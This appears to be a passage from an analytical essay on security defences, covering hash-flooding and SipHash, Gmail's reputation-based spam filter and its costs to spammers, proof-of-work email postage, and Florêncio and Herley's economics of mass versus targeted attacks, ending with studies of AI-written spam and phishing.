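Van Rossum's estimate may have been right, but web servers were among the exceptions, and they matter to far more people than a typical program does. The advisory contains no report of malicious use of the attack between 2003 and 2011, so judged by observed outcomes, Python's decision to wait may have done little harm. But hash tables performed well in those years on keys that nobody had chosen to cause trouble, and they are still just as fast on such keys. That record was sound evidence about those keys, but not about keys chosen by someone trying to stop the server.

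The fix also had little effect on speed. In Crosby and Wallach's early tests, a safer hash function changed the running time of two Perl programs by at most 10% in either direction, even though those programs did little except use hash tables.

### Limits and random seeds

Some vendors responded to the 2011 disclosure by limiting the input. Oracle decided that nothing in Java itself needed fixing, but Tomcat, a Java web server, began to accept at most 10,000 form fields by default. If they all collide, the server makes about 50 million comparisons, which takes a modern processor well under a second. Such a limit protects only the place where it is applied, and Aumasson, Bernstein and Boßlet concluded in their slides, *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded*, that "Patchwork is not helping". Boßlet found that a limit on forms stopped his attack on Rails, a popular system for building websites in Ruby,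 so he sent the keys in JSON, a common data format, and the attack worked.

The more general fix is to make the hash function depend on a secret random number, often called its key (different from the keys in the table). Some sets of inputs still collide, but which ones depends on the secret. If the function is well designed, an attacker therefore cannot prepare colliding inputs in advance. Good performance then depends on the program's random choice, which the attacker cannot see or influence, instead of on the attacker's input being typical. The table stays fast on average for ordinary users.

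This works only if the secret affects which inputs collide. Boßlet's extreme example is a function that takes a random seed and always returns 42. Several of the repairs made after 2011 had a subtler form of this fault. MurmurHash, which Ruby used and Java adopted as an option, mixed in the seed at the start but then scrambled each piece of the input the same way whatever the seed was. An attacker could cancel a change in one piece with a change in the next, producing two inputs that collided for every seed. Python added an option for random seeds in April 2012, but Aumasson and Bernstein (2012) showed in *SipHash* that anyone who saw two of its hash outputs could efficiently work out the secret.

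They also found a problem with universal hashing, the solution that Crosby and Wallach had recommended. It picks a function at random from a family in which any two given inputs are very unlikely to collide. One such function multiplies each part of the input by a secret number and adds up the results. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers (a, b), the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and the slot is the remainder when 3a + 5b is divided by 8. Then (0, 0) and (1, 1) both go in slot 0, as do (2, 2), (3, 3) and every later pair in the series. An attacker who discovers the first collision can therefore predict the rest without knowing the secret numbers.

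Aumasson and Bernstein explain how an attacker might discover a hash function's secret. A lookup takes slightly longer when the slot already contains another key, and repeating the request many times can make the difference measurable. Many programming languages also list a table's contents in hash order, and applications often show that list to users. Crosby and Wallach had described universal hashing as provably secure against their attacks. The proof is correct, but it covers only inputs chosen without any knowledge of the secret, and real hash tables leak information about it.

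### What SipHash added

Aumasson and Bernstein designed SipHash for an attacker who can see the slot number, or even the full hash value, of any input they choose. It is meant to be a pseudorandom function, meaning that nobody without its 128-bit secret can tell its outputs from random numbers. Seeing the outputs for some inputs would then not usefully help an attacker predict the output for another. SipHash starts with four 64-bit numbers that depend on the secret, and repeatedly mixes them with each other and with the input by adding, rotating and combining their bits.

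No proof shows that SipHash achieves this goal. Its designers tried the known kinds of attack, found none that worked, and invited others to attack weakened versions. Universal hashing has a security proof, but the proof covers only attackers who learn less. SipHash is more useful for a hash table that leaks information, because it appears to resist the stronger attacker, even without proof.

Speed had been the main objection to using cryptography in hash tables. On one AMD processor, SipHash took 141 cycles to hash 16 bytes. Two fast non-cryptographic functions took 82 and 126 cycles, and MD5, an older cryptographic function, took 600.

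An attacker who can see which inputs collide can still collect them by trial and error, however good the function is. In a table with 65,536 slots, about one guess in 65,536 lands in the chosen slot, so finding 65,536 colliding keys would take roughly 4.3 billion guesses. The attacker has to send each guess to the server because they don't have the secret. With a public function, they could do the search beforehand and send only the 65,536 keys.

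### Losing the protection again

V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and in the server software Node.js, added a random seed soon after the 2011 disclosure, but a later change accidentally undid this protection in Node.js. Loading a saved copy of V8's memory, called a snapshot, cut its startup time from more than 200 milliseconds to under 3. The snapshot included hash tables built with one seed, so every copy of a Node.js release that used it had the same seed. V8's *About that hash flooding vulnerability in Node.js…* recounts that developers had disabled snapshots for this reason, but turned them back on in 2015 after confusing the hash seed with another random value. Engineers did not notice until May 2017. Ordinary use had not revealed the fault, because hash tables with a fixed seed are just as fast until somebody attacks them. V8 now loads the snapshot, picks a new seed and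 rebuilds the tables.

In 2025 a new hash function in V8 again let attackers create collisions without knowing the seed. Solar Designer (2025), in *Node.js security updates for all active release lines, July 2025*, reproduces an advisory in which the Node.js project rated the flaw "high" but noted that V8's team did not consider it a security vulnerability. The two teams may have different threat models, since a malicious page that freezes a browser tab mainly affects the person who opened it, while a request that freezes a server affects everyone using it.

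Another weakness emerged in March 2026. V8 hashed strings that look like whole numbers, such as "1234", without a secret so that it could quickly recover the number from the hash. The fix, which Chrome leaves switched off, scrambles the number with three secret multipliers in a way that V8 can reverse. The developers report that it made no measurable difference to speed on four sets of benchmarks (Node.js, 2026).

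This repair aims for less protection than SipHash. The repair's developers assume that the attacker cannot see the multipliers or the hash values, and they say that a structural weakness requires no action if such a "blind attacker" cannot exploit it. Aumasson and Bernstein had advised against relying on that assumption, because applications leak so much information through timing and ordering. Some evidence from V8 supports their caution. In *HashWick V8 Vulnerability*, Indutny describes using response times to attack a Node.js server from the same machine. Indutny and the V8 team agreed that such a limited attack was not worth pursuing yet. A year later Indutny tried again to guess the seed and called the results "murky", but still considered every version of V8 then in use vulnerable.

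## Email spam filters: a strong record without a guarantee

Unlike the random seed that protects a hash table, a spam filter has to decide whether each message comes from an attacker. Spammers can test those decisions by opening an account and sending mail to themselves. Even so, Hearn (2014), in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, thought it "not implausible" to say that Gmail had won its war on spam, "for now, at least".

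Mike Hearn had worked on Gmail's anti-abuse team for about four and a half years and had left Google that January. He wrote the account for a mailing list about encrypted messaging, whose readers wanted to know how spam filtering would work without access to the contents of emails. He was unusually frank about the filter's weaknesses, but he was also judging his own team's work.

### How Gmail scored senders

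Early filters looked for suspicious text, which sometimes caught legitimate mail. Gmail once lost the mail of an Italian woman named Olivia Gradina because her name contains "viagra". Spammers could also evade these filters by varying the spelling. Shared lists of abusive IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) worked better, because spammers had to pay for new addresses. But list operators and bulk mailing companies fought over what counted as spam.

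Gmail's filter scored the sender's domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. Domains are harder to obtain than IP addresses and change less often. Taylor (2006) described the method in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*.

The filter first had to identify the domain that sent a message, since anyone can type a false address in the "From" line. It used SPF, a public list of the machines allowed to send mail for a domain, and DomainKeys, a cryptographic signature. Few domains had adopted either, so Google also guessed which machines belonged to which domain. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a reader's summary of Taylor's paper, says that 26% of legitimate mail still had no confirmed sender, while about 40% of spam had one.

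Each domain then received a reputation from 0 (always spam) to 100 (never spam). A score of 70 meant that about 30% of the domain's mail seemed to be spam. The score was a moving average of the filter's own past verdicts and of users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". The clicks counted for much more, so users could correct the filter's mistakes. Leaving a message unmarked also counted as a vote that it was legitimate.

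Metro gives 5 and 80 as example thresholds. Mail from domains scoring below 5 went to the spam folder, mail from domains scoring above 80 went to the inbox, and a separate statistical filter handled the rest. eBay scored 98.2, enough to guarantee delivery, according to a passage from Taylor's paper that Gmail's creator quotes in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007). The method also ended the arguments about how to define spam, because Gmail's users now decided what counted.

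### A spammer who forgets one thing

Google later gave reputations to many other features of a message, such as its links and the IP address that sent it. A bad reputation could spread from one feature to another, so an unknown address that sent a link with a bad reputation got a bad reputation too.

Suppose on Monday a spammer sends pill advertisements from 1,000 hijacked computers, with links to 50 newly bought domains. The spammer's software also writes the date in a format that almost nobody else uses. Users report the messages, and by evening the computers, the domains and the date format all score close to zero.

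On Tuesday the spammer switches to 1,000 other computers and 50 new domains and rewrites the text, but forgets to change the date format. The new computers and domains have no scores yet, but the date format already has a low one, so the filter marks the messages as spam and lowers the score of everything else in them. The spammer fixes the date format on Wednesday, but Tuesday's computers and domains are already useless for sending spam to Gmail, and replacing them costs money.

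The date format is evidence of spam only because it is rare. If millions of ordinary messages used it, the filter would treat it as a sign of legitimate mail. Filters therefore need many features, and each extra one is another that the spammer may forget to change. If a spammer remembered to change each feature 95% of the time, and the slips were independent, all of ten features would be changed in 60% of campaigns, but all of fifty in only 8%.

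Links were the hardest feature for spammers to change, because a spammer with something to sell has to get customers to a shop. Spammers tried breaking up the link and asking readers to reassemble it, but many couldn't or wouldn't, and profits fell. They bought random domains in bulk under cheap endings such as .cc, until the endings themselves acquired bad reputations. After registrars cracked down, spammers switched to free blogs and link-shortening services, which had good reputations. Google responded by connecting its filter to its own hosting services, so that a page would disappear when its reputation fell.

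### The weaknesses Hearn conceded

Hearn wrote that spam filters rely heavily on "security through obscurity, because it works well". Spammers knew that Gmail scored links and sending addresses, but many other features were secret. In the example above, a spammer with a published list of features would have known to change the date format on Monday night.

Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, give two examples of features that Google's users went without because of this secrecy. Sorting the spam folder by how suspicious each message looked would have helped people find legitimate mail in it, and putting spam scores in message headers would have helped people who used other mail programs. Both features would also have helped spammers test their messages. Proofpoint did put its scores in headers, and researchers used them to copy its filter.

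Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the secret features are a weakness, but they do not make the whole system unsound. A spammer who learns that a domain scores zero still has to buy another domain. Google can also replace a feature that spammers have discovered, much as an army replaces a captured key. Replacing a feature is harder than generating a new key, though, because an engineer has to find another feature that separates spam from ordinary mail.

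Spammers could also vote on their own mail. Reputations depend on having many users, so accounts have to be free, and a spammer could open accounts and mark their own messages "not spam". Hearn called this a Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence over a system by creating many false identities, and said it was "not a theoretical problem". If a domain sends 1,000 messages to real people and they report 950 of them, a simple average gives it a score of 5. If the spammer then sends another 19,000 messages to their own accounts and reports none of them, the score rises to about 95. But the spammer must send all those messages and obtain enough accounts to receive them without arousing suspicion, so the attack costs more as accounts become more expensive.

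The third weakness was speed. Gmail had to deliver some mail from unknown senders, because otherwise nobody could report whether it was spam. The first version of the reputation system took hours to update its scores, and spammers tried to finish before the scores changed. Google replaced it with one that updated continuously. Hearn warned that even three minutes would be too slow. A network of hijacked computers sending 10,000 messages a second would deliver 1.8 million in that time. User reports can lag too. Taylor and colleagues noted that when fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, the filter may be trained on the unreported copies as examples of good mail.

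The filter also had to read everyone's mail. If messages were encrypted so that only the recipient could read them, each user's device would have to extract the features. Spammers could then study the software to learn the secret features, and could report good mail that they had never sent. Perrin (2014) pointed out in *Spam-resistance of different systems* that some encrypted services, such as Apple's iMessage, seemed to control spam without scanning messages. He suggested several possible reasons, including that one company controlled every account, which is not true of email.

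### What the defence cost spammers

Spammers exploited several of these weaknesses in practice. Hearn's evidence that the filter still worked is mostly about spammers' costs. Spammers had begun sending from Gmail accounts because other services could not block all mail from a sender as large as Google, so between about 2006 and 2010 much of the team's work went into stopping bulk sign-ups. When the team started, a thousand Gmail accounts cost about $25 on the black market. By 2014 they cost about $100, while a thousand Hotmail accounts cost $10.

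Hearn thought it would be hard to raise the price of accounts much further. Websites that suspect a new user of being a spammer usually ask for a phone number, so that wrongly suspected people can still get in. Once accounts are expensive enough, spammers can profitably buy SIM cards in bulk to pass this check. The need to limit false positives therefore also limited how far Google could raise the price of accounts for spammers.

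*Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues, 2014), a study by researchers from Google, Databricks and George Mason University, provides a partial check on these prices. The researchers bought 4,695 Google accounts that sellers had verified by phone. Their slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, give prices of $85 to $500 per thousand. Google disabled 68% of one batch within a month. Prices fell by 30–40% during the study. Sellers had found a free texting service that gave them a new phone number for each CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs) they solved. They could register 25 accounts per CAPTCHA by linking each number to others. Google restricted these numbers in January, and prices recovered. The researchers suggested watching prices for early warning that a defence is failing.

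The following year, Google (2015) put the price at around $170 per thousand. More recent figures are harder to compare. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language shop selling Gmail accounts from about $1.37 each, but that is a retail price. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that one phone verification costs an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, across hundreds of services.

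The price of fake accounts depends on demand as well as on defences. The Cambridge researchers found that accounts on Telegram and WhatsApp became 12% and 15% more expensive before national elections, probably because more people wanted them. A price rise alone is therefore not proof that a defence has improved. The fall and recovery in price that Thomas and colleagues observed is better evidence, because they also identified the loophole and saw what happened after Google restricted it.

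Google's success also pushed some spammers into a more harmful crime. Hearn wrote that by about mid-2010 their older methods had stopped making money, and some began using stolen passwords to break into accounts on an industrial scale and send spam to the owners' contacts. Gmail had relied heavily on the rule that friends don't spam each other. Hearn said in a later message that the hijackings broke this rule completely, and that it worked again once accounts were more secure. He led the team that worked on securing them, which declared victory in early 2013 after about two and a half years.

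An assessment based on observed outcomes needs to include harm that a defence moves elsewhere. In 2010, a count of only the spam sent by the old methods would have shown a steady improvement. It would have left out hijacked email accounts, and losing control of an account is much worse than receiving an advertisement for pills.

### Postage paid in computing time

Another proposed defence did not have to recognise spam at all. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each email. A few seconds of computing per message would hardly matter to someone sending ten messages a day, but would make it impractical to send ten million.

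Adam Back independently invented the best-known version, hashcash. The sender's computer makes a string from the recipient's address, the time and an extra number, and puts it through a cryptographic hash function. It keeps changing the extra number until the output begins with enough zeros. The output is unpredictable, so the only known method is trial and error. If the first 20 binary digits must be zeros, this takes about a million attempts on average, and each additional zero doubles the work. The recipient can check the answer with one calculation. A spammer cannot reuse the answer for another person, because it contains the original recipient's address.

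This scheme satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because a spammer who knows exactly how it works still needs the computing time. It guarantees that a computer did the work, but not that the sender paid for that computer.

Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They began with spammers who buy their own machines. A suitable computer, with its electricity and internet connection, cost about $1 a day. A spammer running 100 of them might want to earn $100 a day, so each machine would have to bring in $2. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. About one message in 33,000 led to a sale, so advertising would cost $33 per sale, less than the $50 a mortgage lead was worth. At that price, a machine would need to send 2,000 messages a day to earn $2,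 and a puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds would limit it to that number.

They thought spammers were more likely to steal computing time. People were then sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. To reduce spam to 1% of that, the puzzle had to limit spammers to 250 million messages a day. If spammers controlled a million hijacked computers, each computer could send only 250 messages a day, so each puzzle had to take 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes.

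The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. It would need 43 minutes of computing a day for the easier puzzle and almost six hours for the harder one. A computer that stays on could do this, but there is little room for people who send more than average. They could send about four times the average with the harder puzzle and 33 times with the easier one. The limit for the easier puzzle falls to eight times the average because spammers would buy machines up to four times as fast as other people's.

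Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. The harder puzzle would have stopped 1.56% of customers from sending some of their mail, and the easier one 0.62%. But many people switch on their computers shortly before they send a batch of messages. Using the busiest hours instead of the whole day raises the figures to 13% and 5%.

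Some of these numbers were rough. Estimates of how many computers the MyDoom virus had infected that year ranged from half a million to three million, and with three million hijacked machines the puzzle would have to take about 17 minutes. Whether removing almost all spam justifies holding up 1.56% of senders is also a matter of judgement, though those senders would probably include businesses that depend on email. But Clayton wrote in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* that "the bad guys have more computers than the good guys", and spammers could hijack still more. Making the puzzle harder in response would burden everyone else.

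The calculation showed that Dwork and Naor's threat model wrongly assumed that attackers pay for their own computing, but it did not refute their mathematics. According to a report on CircleID, a website about internet policy, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the idea unusable.

### Replies to Laurie and Clayton

Back objected that the analysis ignored schemes that require proof-of-work only for a first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004) replied in *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis* that the aim was to test proof-of-work on its own, and that such additions "introduce lots of complications".

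Liu and Camp (2006) made the fullest reply, in *Proof of Work can Work*. They accepted the calculation and proposed varying the amount of work by the sender's reputation. In the simpler of their two schemes, a new sender's computer must work for 350 seconds on each of the first 14 messages, about 82 minutes in total. The requirement then falls to 10 seconds per message, but returns to 350 as soon as a filter marks one of the sender's messages as spam. Liu and Camp assumed that filters catch 98–99% of spam, so a hijacked computer would face the 350-second requirement almost all the time.

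They also assumed that filters wrongly mark about 1% of legitimate mail, so an honest sender would return to the high price about once every hundred messages, or more than once every two days at 60 messages a day. The numbers for their more elaborate scheme are hard to follow. They estimate that an ordinary sender would spend an average of about 13 seconds per message, although the lowest price in that scheme is 50.

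Liu and Camp may be right that the combination would deter spammers. But it needs a filter that already recognises nearly all spam, so it also has the filter's weaknesses, including fake votes and false positives. A mail service with such a filter could block the spam instead, and the puzzle would then add protection mainly against the few messages the filter missed. Shostack + Friends' *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (2009) noted, three years after Liu and Camp, that its author had never seen a full refutation of Laurie and Clayton.

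Hearn disliked any charge per message because it would apply to wanted bulk mail as well as spam. Facebook sends huge numbers of messages that people want to receive, and mailing lists could not afford to pay. Gmail instead made it expensive to get accounts in bulk. At the 2004 market rate of 0.005 cents per message, a spammer who pays 2.5 cents for an account has to send 500 messages to recover that money, and one who pays 10 cents has to send 2,000. Google can close the account before then. Someone who needs only one account pays nothing, however much legitimate mail they send. Hearn described this as creating "a theoretically impossible situation" in which accounts are free but also cost money to anyone who needs a lot of them.

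### The record up to 2026

Google still puts Gmail's blocking rate at more than 99.9%. In *Every product, safer in all kinds of ways*, Google says Gmail blocks more than 120 million phishing attempts a day. That is less than 1% of the spam Google says it blocks, though phishing does far more harm per message.

The 99.9% figure is too coarse to show whether the filter is improving. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, repeats it even though users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than in the same period a year earlier. The 35% fall covers only scams that users noticed and reported, so it leaves out the ones that fooled them.

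Google's clearest figure for false positives is more than ten years old. On Gmail's official blog, Somanchi (2015) reported that less than 0.1% of the mail in the average inbox was spam, and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who receives 45 legitimate emails a day, the average Laurie and Clayton estimated for 2004, would lose about eight a year. Google's current safety page for Gmail gives no false-positive rate.

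Google can count a false positive only if it finds out about it, usually because a user moves the message out of the spam folder. Taylor argued in 2006 that domains with a score of zero must be spammers, because users would otherwise have unmarked their mail. But Taylor and colleagues later wrote that many users hardly ever look in their spam folders. They also inferred that the filter makes few mistakes because users rarely feel the need to check. It could equally mean that users don't know what they are missing. Having staff examine a random sample of spam folders would give a better estimate but would mean reading private mail.

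A filter can also fail without an attack. Gmail's filter broke down on 24 January 2026, and TechRepublic reported that some users might still see spam warnings in their inboxes after Google announced a fix. A failure that lasted a day or two would barely change an annual average.

### Rules about who may send

Mail services have made it harder to send mail anonymously. According to Twilio, which sends email on behalf of businesses, Gmail now requires senders to use both SPF and DKIM, the successor to DomainKeys. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day also needs DMARC, which checks that the address in the "From" line matches the domain that SPF or DKIM has confirmed. Word to the Wise's *Gmail says your unsubscribe "Needs work"* adds that large mail services told bulk senders to keep complaints below 0.3% of messages. Enforcement was due to start in February 2024 but was delayed because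 senders had trouble meeting the deadlines. Spamhaus (2025), which publishes lists of abusive addresses, described the trend as "no auth, no entry" and expected it to reach small senders eventually.

DKIM relies on cryptography, so this part of the defence resembles one with a guarantee. As long as a domain's signing key stays secret, nobody else should be able to sign mail in its name. But signed mail can still be spam. Spammers can buy a domain and sign their mail correctly, or send it from a hijacked account whose provider signs it. Authentication helps mainly by making reputation scores more reliable, because spammers find it harder to exploit eBay's good score or damage it.

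The new rules also make some mistakes harder to notice. Google began stricter enforcement in late 2025, and TechRepublic reports that Gmail now permanently rejects bulk mail that breaks the rules instead of putting it in the spam folder. The sender gets an error message, but the intended recipient never sees the email. If a small charity has set up its signatures incorrectly, its newsletter may be rejected, and readers can't recover it by clicking "Not Spam".

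### Spam written by AI

AI makes it easy to change an email's text, one of the features that filters examine. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study by the security company and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who examined email from February 2022 to April 2025. The team assumed that people had written almost all the mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used that mail to measure how often their detectors mistook human writing for AI writing. By April 2025, AI had written 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails in which a fraudster tries to get a company to send money.

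Spammers mostly used AI to improve their English and to produce many versions of the same message. The researchers found no significant difference in how urgent the messages sounded, which suggests that the underlying tactics had not changed. Rewording defeats a filter that looks for repeated text, but reputation scores can still catch the message because it has to come from some sender and usually has to contain a working link. These scores are less useful against a fraudster who writes from a hijacked account and simply asks an accountant to pay a bill.

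*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, a member of the research team, is not worried about AI-written spam as long as it remains text. But lead author Hao said in a Columbia Engineering article that better writing makes spam harder to detect. The study cannot measure how much harder, because it used malicious mail that Barracuda had already detected. If AI-written messages get past the filter more often than human-written ones, the true share of spam written by AI could be higher than 51%.

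AI also reduces the work of writing to people individually. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, summarised the results and wrote a tailored message. Of the recipients of these messages, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing and 24.2% for emails personalised by hand.

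Personalising a message with AI cost about three cents. That is 600 times the price of sending an ordinary spam email in 2004, but it comes to only 30 cents per click, before the cost of delivery. Sending each person a different message also gives the filter fewer identical copies to learn from. The experiment measured what people did with the emails, so it does not show how many Gmail would have blocked.

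Defenders can use language models too. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, but also that its AI detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly with no false positives. This is a promising result from a model released in 2024, but the test was far too small to show that the detector is safe to use on everyone's mail. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, zero false positives would be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.8%, which is 16 times the rate Google reported for Gmail in 2015.

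## Weak passwords and the economics of mass attacks

Spam filters can protect people who know nothing about security, but people choose their own passwords, and many choose badly. In one survey, 90% of people reused a password across accounts, and 20% had used a pet's name or an important date. Yet estimates at the time suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked how so many careless people escaped harm.

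### The weakest-link model

Their question is puzzling only under the weakest-link model, which assumes that an attacker will find and use the easiest way in, so one gap defeats the whole defence. Suppose Alice has a strong bank password and up-to-date software, but the answer to her security question is the name of a school she mentions online. The attacker ignores the password and answers the security question. If everyone faced such an attacker, almost everyone with a bad password would lose their account.

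Herley points out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that if a user has to block every attack, blocking all but one is no better than blocking none, so almost every individual precaution would be worthless. Hardly anyone believes this, and a popular textbook softens the model by adding that protection should match the value of what it protects. Herley objects that this doesn't tell users which attacks they can ignore.

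The worst-case model suits one determined attacker with one victim, but it can't describe everybody's situation because there aren't enough attackers. Herley imagines two million of them, about a third of the number of software developers, facing the two billion people who were then online. Each attacker would have 1,000 potential victims, and studying each one for a working day would take about four years.

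### Profit on average

Florêncio and Herley's answer is that an attacker who works at this scale has to make a profit on average. The attacker doesn't know in advance who has a weak defence or money worth stealing, so they pay for every attempt and earn only from the successes. Let d be the share of targets that yield money, G the gain from each of those, and c the cost of each attempt. In simplified form, an attack pays only if

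d × G > c

Suppose one target in 1,000 yields $500 and the rest yield nothing. The attacker then expects to profit only if each attempt costs less than $0.50. At $2 per attempt, the attacker would spend $2,000 to steal $500, and so doesn't attack. At $0.05, stealing the same $500 costs $50. The vulnerable person is equally careless in both cases, but escapes in the first because the attacker can't identify them in advance.

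Florêncio and Herley apply this to people who use their dog's name as a bank password. They suppose that 1% of people do so, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, all three are true of one person in a million. If each account contains $100, the attacker earns an average of a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. The percentages are invented, and people who reveal their dog's name online may well reveal their username too. But even if that made success 100 times as likely, the attacker would earn only one cent per person.

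Florêncio and Herley also suppose that 100 attackers try this and share the proceeds, which cuts the average gain by another factor of 100. This competition may discourage attackers, but it doesn't help the victim, who loses the money whichever attacker succeeds. In one leaked collection, the ten most common passwords opened about 2% of accounts, and every attacker who tries them gets into the same accounts. A bad password is therefore safer if few other people have chosen it. Florêncio and Herley say that diversity matters more than strength. They argue that people can get away with being careless in different ways, though they don't recommend bad passwords.

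A thief who gets into an account must also get the money out. Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. If the bank stops nine thefts in ten, the expected gain in the first example falls from $0.50 to $0.05, and an attempt that costs $0.05 only breaks even. This protects careless customers as well as careful ones. Florêncio and Herley therefore suggest that a bank may gain more by improving its fraud detection than by helping customers protect their passwords.

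One of their examples is out of date. They estimated that a thief with 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords had only a one in ten chance of getting into a single bank account, partly because bank usernames were hard to work out. Many websites now use an email address as the username, so a stolen username and password may work on other sites without any research. Trying stolen logins on other sites is called credential stuffing, and *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of an attack that aims for many victims.

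### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Herley divides attacks made for money into two kinds by how their cost grows. In a scalable attack, such as ordinary phishing, reaching twice as many people costs very little more. Florêncio and Herley suggest that a spammer might reach 350 million people for $100 but could not reach 3.5 million for $1, because much of the cost is fixed. In a targeted attack, the cost is proportional to the number of people attacked, because the attacker has to do some work for each person, such as finding out where they went to school.

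Scalable attacks reach everybody, so everybody needs some defence against them. Their size also makes them easy for defenders to notice. Most people may be able to ignore targeted attacks. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who reaches fewer people must get more than the average from each. Targeting therefore works only if a few people are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can tell who they are.

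Good targets become disproportionately hard to find as they become rarer. Herley claims that a tenfold fall in their density generally reduces the attacker's profit more than tenfold. Suppose a targeted attempt costs $25 and a success brings $500, so at least one attempt in 20 has to succeed for the attacker to break even. In a city of a million people, 1,000 are good targets. The attacker looks for a sign, such as a job title, that fits half of the good targets and 0.5% of everyone else. Attacking everyone with that sign takes about 5,500 attempts, 500 of which succeed, for a profit of about $113,000.

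If only 100 people are good targets, the same sign fits 50 of them and about 5,000 others. The attacker would lose about $100,000 by attacking everyone it fits, so they need a stricter sign. Suppose they find one that fits 10% of the good targets and only 0.01% of everyone else. They make about 110 attempts, 10 of which succeed, for a profit of about $2,250. When the density of good targets falls tenfold, the profit falls fiftyfold, because there are fewer good targets and the attacker can recognise a smaller share of them.

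The exact loss depends on what signs are available, but strong ones are rare. Even after decades of research, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among other women, by the figures Herley cites. The attacker in the second case needs a sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets. Herley does overstate the difficulty in one example. He says that if signs are right 90% of the time when one person in 100 is a good target, they are right only 0.09% of the time when one in 100,000 is. The correct figure is about 0.9%. His error comes from using an approximation that doesn't work for probabilities as high as 90%.

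Many attacks combine the two kinds. Sending a million emails about a Nigerian fortune takes little effort, but persuading someone who replies to hand over money takes hours. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that the absurd story helps the scammer by putting off sceptical people, who might otherwise reply and take up those hours without paying.

Defenders can use this too. Herley suggests that banks create fake accounts only to take up attackers' time. Nine fake accounts for every real one would reduce d to a tenth, as long as attackers couldn't tell them apart.

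### Layers instead of links

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman criticises the weakest-link slogan for a different reason. He argues that a properly designed system is not a chain. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock in a house still has to deal with the alarm. The argument does not depend on attackers being few or wanting a profit, since it would hold even if every house had its own determined burglar.

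Hoepman's other examples include a payment card that stores money on a chip. If someone breaks the chip's security and adds money to the card, the operator can notice that the card's spending doesn't match the operator's records. The operator then blacklists the card's number and shops' card readers refuse it, so the attack works only for a short time.

Layers help most when they fail independently. If a burglar can defeat one lock in ten and, independently, one alarm in ten, they get past both one time in 100. But a second layer adds very little if the same trick defeats both, as in Yudkowsky's example of keys hidden on one disk.

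### What the averages leave out

Some people can lose heavily even when the average loss is low. Five per cent of two billion people is 100 million, so even the reassuring estimate allowed for that many people to have accounts hijacked every year. In the example with d = 1/1,000, the average loss is $0.50 because one person loses $500 and the other 999 lose nothing. A bank that refunds its customers can treat the average loss as a cost of doing business, but a victim who gets no refund bears the full $500.

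The attacker's profit is also a poor measure of the victim's loss. Herley describes the case of Mat Honan, a Wired journalist. After several hours of work, attackers got into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and erased several devices. Honan thought it fortunate that they hadn't gone on to his bank account, but Herley replies that they would probably have struggled to make any money. Herley may be right, but the attackers did serious damage without making any. Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that their model leaves out attackers who want revenge, fame or access to a particular person's account.

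Florêncio and Herley agree that people need to worry about their weakest link if an attacker is willing to spend time on them individually. But it is hard to know who these people are. Someone who starts a new job approving a company's payments may become worth a week of a criminal's time, even though their passwords are the same as before.

Some defences also depend on other people being less protected. Florêncio and Herley thought attackers had little reason to target bank accounts that required a one-time code, because accounts with only a password were just as valuable and easier to rob. As more banks require codes, attackers have more reason to work out how to get past them.

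The most serious problem is that c can fall. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort" and accepts that if attacks cost nothing, the profit condition would protect nobody. Alice would then have to block every attack. He argued that the cost could never be exactly zero, but in the first example attacks become profitable once it falls below $0.50.

### What AI does to the cost

Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have had to choose between attacking many people crudely and attacking a few carefully, and that language models will let them attack many people carefully. In 2011 Florêncio and Herley thought it "clearly impractical" for a thief to read through 1,000 hijacked Facebook accounts in search of bank usernames, but a language model can do that kind of reading.

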